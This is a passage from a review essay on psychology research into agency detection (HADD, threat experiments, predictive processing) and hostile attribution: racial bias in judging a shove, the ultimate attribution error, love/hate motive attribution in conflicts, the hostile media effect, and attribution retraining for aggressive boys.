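Both versions rely on error management theory. It takes the rule from the school corridor example, which weighs how much harm each kind of error does, and applies it to natural selection, as Haselton and Nettle did with the snake and the stick. But false alarms do harm too. Andersen asks how a detection system so prone to false alarms could also be accurate enough for people to hunt large animals in groups. In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) add that someone who hears a predator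 should run. Wondering what it thinks or wants takes effort and would slow her down, so the argument doesn't explain why people would go on to imagine a mind.

The theory makes testable predictions. When the evidence is unclear, people should be more likely to report an agent who isn't there than to miss one who is. This imbalance should grow as the evidence gets less clear and, in Barrett's version, when people feel threatened.

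### Triangles that were meant to look alive

Supporters of HADD often cite an experiment that tests none of these predictions. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a box and asked what they saw. Almost everyone described human dramas involving anger or jealousy.

Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that Heider and Simmel made the shapes move like agents on purpose, to test whether movement alone, without faces or body language, could convey a motive. Later researchers found that viewers stop seeing agents, or struggle to make sense of the film, when one of these movement cues is changed or removed. Viewers of the original correctly work out the story the film-makers wanted to tell, without believing that a triangle is alive and jealous, so their response is not the false alarm it appears to be.

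In signal detection terms, HADD is a theory about false alarms, while the animation measures hits. To test HADD, a researcher needs to show people something with no agent in it and see whether they detect one anyway.

### Snakes, horror music and a dark basement

In six experiments reported in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tried various ways of frightening 233 people, mostly students in Amsterdam.

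In four of the experiments, participants watched two-second clips of moving white dots. On half the trials, 12 of the dots marked the joints of a walking person, hidden among 48, 96 or 192 others. On the other half, the computer scattered those 12 dots so they no longer formed a person. Participants then said whether they had seen a human. Another experiment used films of moving shapes, adapted from Heider and Simmel's. In the last experiment, participants listened to three-second bursts of white noise, half of which contained a voice saying a Dutch number.

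To measure bias, the researchers calculated what signal detection theory calls the criterion, c:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. Suppose someone spots 60 percent of the walkers and wrongly reports one on 26 percent of the trials that have none. Her c is −(0.25 − 0.64) ÷ 2, or about 0.2. A positive score means she leans towards answering "nobody there". HADD predicts a negative score, and an even lower one under threat.

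| Threat and comparison | Task | People analysed | Anxiety, threat and comparison (1 to 5) | p for a change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of snakes and guns; skydivers and fireworks | Walker in dots | 30 | Not measured | 0.72 |
| Pictures of snakes and guns; dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walker in dots | 32 | 1.9 and 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Horror music; neutral music | Walker in dots | 31 | 2.6 and 1.9 | 0.07 |
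| The same music, separate groups | Walker in dots | 58 | Not reported | 0.16 |
| Horror music; neutral music | Moving shapes | 37 | 1.5 and 1.1 | 0.82 |
| Virtual dark basement; virtual desert | Voice in noise | 31 | 2.8 and 1.8 | 0.26 |

Threat did not reliably change the bias in any of the experiments. In the basement experiment, which frightened people most, participants reported slightly more voices in the desert.

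The direction of the bias is an even bigger problem for HADD. In all five experiments with a hidden person or voice, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there. Across all six experiments, they reported an agent or an intention on 26 percent of the trials that contained none, but in those five they missed real agents even more often. Adding distracting dots made them less accurate but no more inclined to report a person, and louder noise made them more inclined to say that there was no voice.

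The moving shapes were the exception. People saw intention in 96 percent of the films that showed it, such as one shape chasing another, and in 10 percent of films where shapes bounced off walls like billiard balls. But they also saw it in 55 percent of films where shapes drifted at random. Overall, they saw intention in 54 percent of the films, though only a third showed it. Maij and colleagues describe the bias as close to zero, which seems to understate it given these percentages.

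There are other possible explanations, though. The randomly moving shapes never touched, so they may have seemed to be avoiding each other. People answering a yes-or-no question may also assume each answer is right about half the time. And the task concerned whether a movement was deliberate, which is closer to Rosset's intentionality bias than to sensing someone in the dark.

The horror music made the intentional movements seem nastier, with an average rating of 7.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.6 under neutral music, but it didn't make people see intention more often. This effect did not reliably appear for the random films. It is only one result among many, but it raises the possibility that fear affects what people think an agent wants more than whether they think one is there.

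One objection to counting these experiments against HADD is that each could easily have missed a modest effect, because Maij and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a large one (d = 0.77). However, pooling 130 people from four of the experiments still showed no effect of threat (p = 0.78). A more serious objection is that the threats were mild and unrelated to the task. For example, seeing a picture of a snake gave participants no reason to expect a person among the dots.

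Participants also lost nothing by missing a walker, and that is hard to fix. Heavy fines for misses would lead any sensible person to report more walkers, whether or not they had an evolved device for detecting agents. But a defender of HADD can say that, without the fines, nothing in the experiment triggered the device.

Other studies have linked threat to perceiving agency. Maij and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoskin and colleagues in which threatening pictures led people to hear speech that wasn't there, but only if they were anxious by temperament. Nieuwboer and colleagues found that people attribute more intention to threatening events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. But judging whether an eruption is intended doesn't require detecting anything, since everyone can see the volcano.

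### Five minutes in the fog

A better test would make people afraid of the agents they were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tried this with Czech and Slovak volunteers in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Each volunteer spent five minutes in a headset, following a path through a dark virtual forest in thick fog. A recording had told them that beings lived there and that they should press a button whenever they felt they had detected one.

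The researchers randomly assigned people to hear that the beings were hostile or that they were neutral, and tried to keep the expected number of beings the same. The forest contained no beings, so every press was a false detection. They excluded 28 people under a rule about guessing the study's purpose, which left 199.

| | Told the beings were hostile | Told the beings were neutral |
|---|---|---|
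| Average anxiety score (9 to 45) | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| Average button presses | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation of presses | 8.2 | 4.3 |

The hostile description made people more anxious. They also pressed the button more often, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.060, d ≈ 0.27). Because one person pressed 61 times, the researchers also ran a count model without that person's data. In that model, the hostile group's press rate was about 46 percent higher, with the same p-value.

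Szymanek and colleagues rightly conclude that they found no compelling evidence for the effect, but they didn't find evidence against it either. They had decided that a d of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their test could not rule out an effect that big. Their interval for the difference, 0.34 to 3.19 extra presses, excludes zero, although a few people who press constantly can distort an interval like that. The result is inconclusive but leans towards HADD, and a larger study could easily go either way.

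People who reported more anxiety also pressed more (a correlation of 0.24). Fear could have caused false detections, but people rated their anxiety after the walk, so thinking that someone was there could also have made them anxious. Heart rates might have helped to settle this, but the monitors gave some impossible readings.

When describing their presses, people mentioned sounds far more often than sights, and only three reported seeing a being or figure. Some realised they had been hearing their own virtual footsteps. As with the horror music, threat clearly affected what sort of agent people had in mind. The hostile group imagined predators or the internet monster Slenderman, while the neutral group imagined forest fairies and creatures that were "shy and harmless".

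The button presses can't show that people detect too many agents in general. The experimenters had falsely told everyone that the forest was inhabited, so it was reasonable for a person who believed this and heard footsteps to press the button. Despite the fog, the footsteps and the false information, about 35 percent of participants never pressed it, which isn't what one would expect from a hyperactive agency detection device.

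### Expecting company

Andersen thinks that expectations of this kind explain false detections better than HADD does. He bases his account on predictive processing (also called predictive coding), the neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It does this roughly according to Bayes' rule, relying more on prior expectations when the evidence is poor.

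Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone is on the path ahead. In daylight she sees an empty path, which is ten times as likely if nobody is there, so her estimate drops to 4 percent. In fog she sees only grey, which is equally likely whether or not someone is there, so her estimate stays at 30 percent. If she had started at 5 percent, it would have stayed at 5. Fog therefore produces false detections mainly in people who already expected someone to be there, and explaining this doesn't require a special device for detecting agents.

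On Andersen's account, people should also mistakenly detect things that aren't agents. In his example, something your shoe bumps into in the dark feels like a snake in a snake pit and like a stone in a quarry. He proposes an experiment in which people look for tumbleweed in a virtual world that has none. If he is right, poor visibility should make them see tumbleweed anyway, which HADD gives no reason to expect.

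Some direct evidence supports his view. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and others, which Szymanek and colleagues took as their model, people who expected more agents or had a poorer view reported more agents in an empty environment. In a later experiment on hearing voices in noise, described by Willard and Russell-Wilks, people who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, and people who expected few missed some that were. The misses are a particular problem for HADD, because low expectations shouldn't so easily cause a device built to avoid misses to miss a voice.

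The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that the weak magnetic fields of his "God helmet" could make 80 percent of people sense an unseen presence. Pehr Granqvist and colleagues in Sweden borrowed the equipment and tested it double-blind, with the magnetic field on for some people and off for others. The field made no difference, but suggestible people were more likely to report unusual experiences. Persinger disputed how they had used the equipment. Andersen and a Danish team then put people in a helmet that could not produce the effect and told them they would sense a presence, which was enough for some of them to sense one.

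Predictive processing has its own weakness, because a researcher can explain almost any number of false detections by assuming a suitable prior. Evolution might have supplied one. Szymanek and colleagues discuss a possible "hyperprior", a built-in tendency to think agents more probable when they could be dangerous. In practice, that would be hard to distinguish from HADD. It would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary reasoning, because people may expect hostile beings to come after them and shy ones to keep away. So even a clear difference between the two groups in the forest would not have shown which of these caused it.

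### Is there anything left to defend?

Willard and Russell-Wilks write that HADD has gained "no supportive empirical evidence in almost 30 years". That is slightly too strong, given results like Hoskin's and the near miss in the forest. Andersen also cites a study in which believers in the paranormal saw a walker among moving dots when none was there more often than sceptics did, although the difference disappeared when there were many dots. But these results concern particular people or conditions, and none of them shows that people in general see agents too readily, which is the theory's central claim.

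Willard and Russell-Wilks note that people who see faces in clouds or in the fronts of cars correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second and don't conclude that the car is alive. They also think the theory is wrong about where gods come from, since people rarely expect to see a god moving in the bushes.

They propose that belief in supernatural agents comes from a slow and effortful search for explanations. When something important happens and no simpler cause is available, people fall back on a familiar kind of cause, a mind. If an angry being sent the storm, they can also try to placate that being. One of their examples comes from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's 1937 work on witchcraft beliefs among the Azande of central Africa. A granary had collapsed on some people, and the Azande blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard pointed out that termites had eaten the supports.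 The Azande already knew that, but the termites didn't explain why the granary fell at that moment and on those people.

This seems a better account of witchcraft than any theory about rustling leaves. It also fits the decline in talk of angry spirits where people have learned about germs and weather systems. But it doesn't explain why someone hears footsteps behind her in the dark, since she hears them without a long search for a cause. HADD was meant to explain both the footsteps and the gods, which may need separate explanations. Willard and Russell-Wilks also rely on earlier research, and have yet to test their proposal against its rivals.

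The philosopher Andrew Ross Atkinson defended HADD in 2024. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, he argues that researchers have confused two claims: that HADD helped religion to begin, and that it helps to maintain religious belief now. He thinks they have rejected HADD with only the second claim in mind, and that error management theory can support both. He also found it unclear who deserves the main credit for the idea of HADD, according to CMAC's *What’s New in Religion, Brain, and Behavior?*, a guide to the journal issue that carried his article.

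Atkinson is right that these are different claims. The finding that religious students don't report more walkers than other students is very little evidence about how religion began. But Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both claims assume people over-detect agents, which nobody has shown. Limiting the theory to the distant past also makes it harder to test. Szymanek and van Elk (2024) warn in *Testing the enactive model of agency detection* that a hypothesis about evolutionary history may be impossible to falsify.

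### Losing control

Feeling a lack of control, like fear, might make people see things that aren't there. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments on this feeling. People who lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. Whitson and Galinsky argued that these people had a greater need for structure, and that finding a pattern helped to satisfy it.

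Only some of those patterns involve agents. People can see an image in visual noise or a false correlation between two shares without perceiving an agent, but someone who perceives a conspiracy believes there are hidden agents and usually that they mean harm. If losing control really made people see conspiracies, it would be a cause of both false detection and hostile attribution.

Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder could not reproduce the effect in seven experiments, published as *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). Three experiments measured magical thinking, two the detection of agents, one conspiracy beliefs and one paranormal beliefs. Threatening people's sense of control had no apparent effect on any of these. Small studies can miss a real effect, so they also used Bayesian analyses to compare how well the data fit an effect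 and no effect, and found that the data favoured no effect.

They also re-ran a recent meta-analysis of experiments that threatened people's sense of control. They found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and the remaining effect was fairly small. That estimate covers control threats in general, and only one of the seven new experiments measured conspiracy beliefs. There is therefore only weak evidence that losing control makes people believe in conspiracies, and limited evidence that it doesn't.

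An ineffective method could explain some of the failures, but not all of them. Researchers often try to lower people's sense of control by asking them to recall an event from their own lives, and van Elk and Lodder doubt that this has much effect. If it doesn't, their own experiments never tested what happens when people lose control. But the virtual basement used by Maij and colleagues did lower it. Participants rated their control there at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the desert, and still didn't report more voices.

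It's also possible that losing control matters only when things are going badly. *Lacking Control* (2011) reported two experiments in which people without control saw more illusory patterns in negative circumstances but fewer in positive ones. However, two experiments are a weak basis for rescuing the theory, particularly in a field with strong publication bias.

*Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) found that people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were also more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural. This finding doesn't depend on a loss of control, so some people may well find patterns everywhere, even if making others feel helpless doesn't have the same effect.

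People easily detect agents, even in a few moving dots or a triangle that seems to be chasing something. In fog, they often detect beings they have been told to expect. But no experiment has shown that people generally detect more agents than their evidence and expectations warrant. It's still unclear whether fear of the agents themselves makes people detect more of them.

Szymanek and van Elk suggest experiments that come closer to the situation Guthrie and Barrett had in mind. In most existing studies, participants have nothing to do except look for agents. They could instead gather fruit in a virtual forest until an intruder interrupts them, and the number of hiding places could vary between forests. If participants kept looking up from the fruit without being told to expect anyone, that would be much better evidence for HADD than if they pressed a button because an experimenter had told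 them the forest was full of monsters.

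## A shove and a news broadcast: hostile readings between groups

The boys in Dodge's puzzle experiment knew almost nothing about the rival next door. Outside a laboratory, people can often tell a stranger's group from his skin colour, accent or badge, and they may expect trouble from that group. *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (Duncan, 1976) tested whether race changes how people interpret a shove.

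White American undergraduates watched a videotape that they believed was a live conversation between two men in another room. At several points, they labelled the behaviour they had just seen, using categories that Duncan had adapted from a method for coding group discussions. The conversation grew heated, and one man gave the other an ambiguous shove. Depending on the tape, each man was either black or white.

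The students were more likely to call the shove violent when a black man gave it. Knowt's *duncan*, an anonymous set of study notes on the paper, gives figures of 75 percent for a black man and 17 percent for a white man, from a sample of 104. The notes are a weak source for exact numbers, and it's unclear from them whether each percentage combines black and white victims. But the direction of the difference matches Duncan's own summary, and chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, even with only 26 students per tape.

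The students also tended to attribute a white man's shove to the situation (perhaps the other man had provoked him) and a black man's shove to the kind of person he was.

Duncan interpreted the result to mean that the idea of violence came to mind more easily when the man was black. In the terms used for the school corridor, the students may have had a higher prior for violence from a black man, or a lower threshold for using the word. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured whether the students thought the shove was violent, which isn't quite the same as whether they thought the man meant harm. Two men can't give exactly the same shove, so some of the gap could be due to the acting.

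Correll, Park and Judd relate Duncan's result to the case of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed black man whom New York police shot dead in 1999. The officers couldn't tell what he was reaching for. The researchers raise the possibility that the officers interpreted his movement using a stereotype linking black people to violence.

### A stereotype or a grudge against outsiders?

Duncan's students were all white, so they might have been suspicious of black men in particular or of anyone outside their own group. Sagar and Schofield, in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions* (1980), separated these two explanations by testing 40 black and 40 white sixth-grade boys. The boys saw black and white characters perform ambiguously aggressive acts. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the character was black.

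Black boys judged black characters more harshly, which a shared stereotype can explain but hostility towards outsiders can't. Since even its targets have absorbed the stereotype, it is probably also in the text that language models learn from. However, when the boys rated the characters' personalities, they mostly went by what each one did rather than by his race. Duncan, by contrast, found that race affected judgements of character too.

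Race doesn't affect every judgement of intent either. In the first experiment of *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* (2024), non-black participants judged a black man more harshly than a white man only when the man had wanted to kill someone but the death came about by a fluke. The researchers had considered the possibility that participants would be harsher on the black man in every condition. Race may matter most when a case can reasonably be judged in more than one way, as the aggressive boys' suspicions seemed to matter most after the ambiguous crash.

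### The ultimate attribution error

In 1979, the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed a broader pattern, the ultimate attribution error. People put an outgroup's bad acts down to character, and its good acts down to luck, circumstances or some other special reason. They do the reverse for their own group. For example, a football fan might conclude that a rival fan who keeps a lost wallet is dishonest, but that one who hands it in did so only because somebody was watching.

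This habit would stop a prejudiced person from learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. She meets ten of its members, of whom six treat her well and four treat her badly. Each bad act is twice as likely if the group is hostile, and each good act is half as likely. If she counts everything, the odds of hostility are 2⁴ × (½)⁶, or 1 to 4, so her estimate falls from 50 to 20 percent. If she explains away the good acts, the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and her estimate rises to 94 percent, even though most of the members she met treated her well.

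In 1974, Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi gave 30 Hindu office clerks in southern India short descriptions of a Hindu or a Muslim behaving well or badly, such as a shopkeeper who is generous to a customer or cheats him. The clerks chose the most likely cause of the behaviour from a list. They mostly credited a Hindu's good behaviour to his character and blamed his bad behaviour on circumstances, but they judged the Muslim much less favourably. Because no Muslims took part, the study, like Duncan's, leaves open whether the participants were loyal to their own group or shared a stereotype that some Muslims also held.

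Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found fairly consistent support for parts of Pettigrew's idea. People were more likely to credit good acts to character, and less likely to blame bad acts on it, when the person acting belonged to their own group. They also tended to explain away an outgroup's success as luck, unusual effort or an easy task. But the whole pattern rarely appeared at once, and not every group favoured itself. When Hewstone and Colleen Ward repeated the Indian study in Malaysia, Malay students favoured their own group but Chinese students did not. So some groups make the ultimate attribution error in some places, and a group's standing in its society may affect whether it does.

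### Love for us and hatred for them

Two sides can agree that an attack was deliberate and still disagree about the motive. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014, *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*) interviewed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians face to face. They asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. For each question, participants rated two possible reasons, the supporters' love of their own side and their hatred of the other, from 1 (certainly no) to 4 (certainly yes).

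| Motive for supporting the violence | Israelis' average rating | Palestinians' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis: love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis: hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians: love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians: hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Each side rated love above hatred as its own motive and hatred above love as the other side's, although Palestinians rated their own two motives almost equally. Waytz and his colleagues found the same pattern among 285 American Democrats and Republicans. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, and the other party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate.

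In the table, Israelis and Palestinians agree on more than the paper's headline suggests. They gave almost the same rating to hatred as a Palestinian motive (3.27 and 3.29), but Israelis rated love as a Palestinian motive more than a point lower than Palestinians did. By the Palestinians' own answers, an Israeli who thinks hatred is behind the rockets is right about that, and is wrong only in thinking there is little else behind them. On Israeli motives, the two groups disagreed mostly about hatred, which Palestinians rated more than a point higher than Israelis did.

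These ratings don't show anyone's actual motives. People may be reluctant to admit to hatred, or may not recognise it in themselves. Waytz and colleagues say they use "bias" to mean a tendency rather than an error, but they also describe the ratings of the other side as "biased, if not erroneous", which treats each group's account of its own motives as correct.

They offer two explanations. People show affection mostly among family and friends, where their enemies can't see it, but show anger in front of their enemies. An Israeli may have seen many angry Palestinians on television but never eaten dinner with a Palestinian family. People may also want to believe that their own side is the loving one. More contact might help if the problem is mainly that love is hard to see, but it would do less for people who don't want to see it.

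In a further survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred rather than love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23), less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15), and more likely to believe that Palestinians can't change (0.27). The paper calls these attitudes consequences of the bias, but they could equally be causes, since someone who has already given up on negotiations has a reason to think the worst of the other side. The correlations are also modest; one of −0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in willingness to negotiate.

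### Paying people to be accurate

Waytz and colleagues then tried to change the belief with money. They asked 331 American Democrats and Republicans to rate their own party's motives and then the other party's. Before the second set of ratings, they told a random half that they could earn a $12 bonus for an accurate answer.

| Motives of the other party (1 to 7) | No bonus | Bonus offered |
|---|---|---|
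| Love | 3.89 | 4.70 |
| Hate | 5.27 | 4.35 |

The offer reversed the usual pattern. Without it, people thought their opponents acted more from hate than love, and with it, they thought the opposite. Their ratings also came close to how people in the study described their own party, which was 4.66 for love and 4.09 for hate. (About 80 percent of the participants leaned Democratic, so this is mostly Democrats' guesses about Republicans set beside Democrats' descriptions of themselves.)

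It is less clear that anybody changed their mind. The researchers had told everyone that they would compare the answers with the opposing party's. A Democrat who wanted the $12 therefore had to guess what Republicans would say about themselves, and could guess "compassion" while still believing that they were hateful and wouldn't admit it. Some other answers count against this interpretation. People offered the bonus were slightly more optimistic about the parties reaching agreement and slightly less inclined to think their opponents could never change (d = 0.24 for both), though they were not reliably more willing to negotiate.

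Even on the cynical reading, people can describe how their opponents see themselves when they have a reason to try. A negotiator needs that skill whether or not she believes the description. But Waytz and colleagues tested payment only on American party supporters in an online survey, and they acknowledge that it might work differently in a violent conflict.

### Thirty-six minutes of news

So far, the person under suspicion has belonged to the other side. In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in Beirut's Sabra and Chatila refugee camps, shortly after Israeli troops entered the west of the city. People argued bitterly about how much Israel was to blame, and both sides accused the American television networks of favoring the other. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports an experiment that used this coverage.

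They showed 144 Stanford students six news segments from NBC, ABC and CBS, lasting 36 minutes in total. Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Before watching, the pro-Israeli students gave Israel 22 percent of the responsibility for the massacre on average, and the pro-Arab students gave it 57 percent. Most watched in small groups with people from the other camps, so they saw the same pictures in the same room. These were their average answers afterwards:

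| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of the coverage (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

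Each side thought the programmes were slanted against it, and each thought the editors privately disagreed with it. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. The judgement about the editors is the closest to hostile attribution, because the students used a broadcast they disliked to infer the motives of people they had never met.

This result is surprising because partisans usually interpret evidence as support for their views. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, with mixed results, on whether it deters crime. Each group accepted the study it liked, criticized the other and became more convinced of its position. One might have expected students watching the news from Beirut to do the same and feel vindicated.

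### Different contents or different standards

Vallone and colleagues think that someone who has spent years accepting evidence that supports her side and dismissing the rest will believe the facts are overwhelmingly in her favour, so a balanced programme will look unbalanced to her. She and her opponent could agree about everything the programme contained and still both call it unfair, because they disagree about what a fair programme would contain.

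They also suspected that the two sides perceive the same programme differently, because a viewer may notice or remember the attacks on her side better than the points in its favour. Suppose a report makes ten points, five for each side. A viewer who believes an honest report would have made eight points for her side thinks this one is three short. If she also remembers only three of the five favourable points, she thinks it is five short.

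The Stanford students seem to have done both. The two camps' estimates of favourable and unfavourable references were far apart, which suggests that they perceived or remembered the content differently. They still disagreed strongly about fairness after the researchers adjusted statistically for the content each student reported, which suggests that they also applied different standards.

A student who was angry about the coverage might have exaggerated the number of unfavourable references to complain, without remembering the programme any differently. Vallone and colleagues answer this objection with the question about neutral viewers. Partisans would presumably like to think that an open-minded person would agree with them, yet each group predicted that the programmes would turn neutral viewers against its side. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because predicting that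 a programme will mislead people is also a way of complaining about it.

The neutral students' estimates of the content were very close to those of the pro-Israeli students, but the researchers advise against concluding that only the pro-Arab students misperceived it. Americans in general tended to favour Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. The neutral students who knew more about the conflict also rated the slant about midway between the two camps' ratings. Nobody had measured how balanced the coverage really was, so, as with an ambiguous provocation, there was no right answer to compare anyone with, and either camp, though not both, could have been right about the direction of the slant.

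In both camps, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). This may be because better-informed viewers can think of more things the programme left out. They are also likely to care more about the conflict, and knowledge and caring were too closely linked in this sample to separate their effects.

### How often it happens

The effect does not always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Of the minority who saw bias, 89 percent thought it was directed against their own candidate. The researchers later asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of these supporters had strong feelings about either man, and the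 election was over by then.

In 2011, Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296, equivalent to a d of about 0.6. In a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer criticises their statistical methods and the mix of studies they included. Some of these studies asked people about the news in general, so nobody could know whether the coverage participants had in mind was balanced.

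Krismer preregistered a stricter analysis, limited to experiments in which two opposing camps judged the same material and could say which way it leaned. The 23 qualifying studies had an average effect of 0.67 (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93) in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. Twelve of these studies were also in the earlier analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. But that agreement makes it unlikely that the earlier estimate depended on loose methods.

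The original experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Krismer calculates its effect size at 2.24, the largest of the 46 in his analysis, and later studies have tended to find smaller ones. Vallone and his colleagues deliberately chose an issue that aroused fierce and lasting partisanship and recruited from student associations on both sides, so most people reading about most disputes will be less suspicious than their participants were.

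It is still unclear who is most prone to the effect. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect when people were more involved in the issue, which fits the failure with the Carter and Reagan articles. Krismer found no reliable difference, but he classified whole studies as high or low in involvement, which can't show whether the most involved people within a study see the most bias. He also tested Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt's suggestion that people see hostility mainly in material with a large audience, because they worry about its effect on others. As predicted, the average effect was larger for material with a wide reach (0.71) than for material with a narrow reach (0.20), but the difference was not significant, and only three studies used narrow-reach material.

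Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 Americans, most of them Democrats or Republicans, material from Fox News and MSNBC. Partisans found content from the other side hostile, but not the news outlets themselves. Unlike the Beirut experiment, this one used openly partisan channels, so a Democrat who finds a Fox segment hostile may be right.

### When both sides suspect the referee

In the hostile media effect, people misread the intent of someone who has no part in their quarrel. Suppose a teacher investigates the fight in the school corridor and reports that the boy bumped the girl by accident, that he should have stopped to apologise, and that the girl shouldn't have hit him. The girl, who is sure he did it on purpose, hears the teacher making excuses for him. The boy, who is sure he did nothing wrong, hears the teacher blaming him for being attacked. Each may decide that the teacher has taken the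 other's side and then distrust what she says next.

Vallone and colleagues expect referees, marriage counsellors and labour arbitrators to face the same accusations. They didn't test any of these groups, and a mediator has an advantage over a television editor because she can answer questions and correct misunderstandings. But neither a mediator nor a ceasefire monitor can assume that acting impartially will make either side see her as impartial.

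What might help depends on which of the two mechanisms is at work. If people misremember what the monitor reported, she can show them a transcript and count the points on each side. That won't satisfy someone who counts correctly but thinks an honest report would have been much harsher on the enemy, because that person disagrees with her about the conflict itself.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that people in such jobs are being fair, though they sometimes take comfort in them. The two camps at Stanford rated the slant at 2.9 and 6.7, each about 1.9 points from the midpoint between them. Suppose that partisanship shifts every rating by that much, and that a monitor's report favours one side by a point, so that an accurate rating would be 6 instead of 5. The side she favours would rate the report at 4.1 and the other side at 7.9. Both would complain that she was against them, but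 only the second side would be right.

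## Teaching aggressive children to consider accidents

If suspicion makes children aggressive, making them less suspicious should reduce their aggression. Attribution retraining attempts this with lessons that teach aggressive children to look for and consider non-hostile explanations. The American psychologists Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham published one of the earliest trials in 1993. *Reducing aggressive behavior and increasing motivation in school* (Hudley, Graham and Taylor, 2007) describes that trial and the ones that followed it.

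Hudley and Graham enrolled 108 African-American elementary school boys, according to the 2007 review. Hudley (1994), in *Attribution Retraining and Behavior Change among Highly Aggressive and Nonaggressive African-American Boys*, reports 101 boys in grades three to five for what appears to be the same trial. They counted a boy as aggressive if his teacher rated him above average for aggression and his classmates named him as aggressive more often than was usual in his class. The other boys' behavior was about average.

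The researchers randomly assigned each boy to the lessons (called BrainPower), attention training, or neither. The attention training controlled for the possibility that boys would behave better simply because a friendly graduate student took them out of class twice a week. The boys' teachers didn't know which course each boy was taking.

### Intention detectives

Each BrainPower group had four aggressive boys and two others. The groups met for an hour twice a week for six weeks, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *The Aggression Solution*.

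The boys first learned to tell accidental, helpful and hostile acts apart. In a lesson called "The Intention Detective", they spent two days on the playground collecting evidence about what other children meant to do, then explained their conclusions to the group.

Next the boys practised on cases where they couldn't tell why something had happened. They acted out a scene in which another child spills their milk at lunch, listed possible causes, and discussed which one to assume. The leader recommended first assuming it was an accident, because a boy who does so keeps his friends and stays out of trouble. The last lessons linked these judgements to peaceful responses and included rules for real danger, such as finding an adult straight away if someone makes a threat.

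The playground lesson trains discrimination, in the sense used for the corridor example. The leader's reasons for the advice about spilled milk instead concern the consequences of a false alarm, and they would apply even if the boy estimated hostility accurately. A boy could follow that advice by raising his threshold for retaliation while remaining just as suspicious. So BrainPower never changed attribution alone, and a drop in aggression could come from any part of the program.

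### What changed in 1993

After the lessons, the boys who took them gave fewer hostile explanations for imaginary provocations, reported less anger and approved less of retaliation. The other two groups showed no reliable change. But the results came from the boys' own answers to stories much like the ones they had practised, and some boys may just have learned what the leaders wanted to hear.

Within a month, each aggressive boy also worked with a partner on an unsolvable puzzle. Boys who had taken BrainPower were less likely than boys in either comparison group to think the partner had made them fail on purpose. Frey et al. (2005) add that the BrainPower boys were less angry and less verbally aggressive during the task.

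Teachers' ratings of aggression fell reliably only among the aggressive boys who had taken the lessons. This is the most persuasive result, since the teachers didn't know which boys had taken them. It would be more persuasive if the 2007 review reported how much further the ratings fell for these boys than for the other groups. Hudley reported in 1994 that the trained boys were also less likely to be disciplined at school, but the 2007 review reports no effect and notes that the records included unrelated offences such as truancy.

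### A larger trial with school staff

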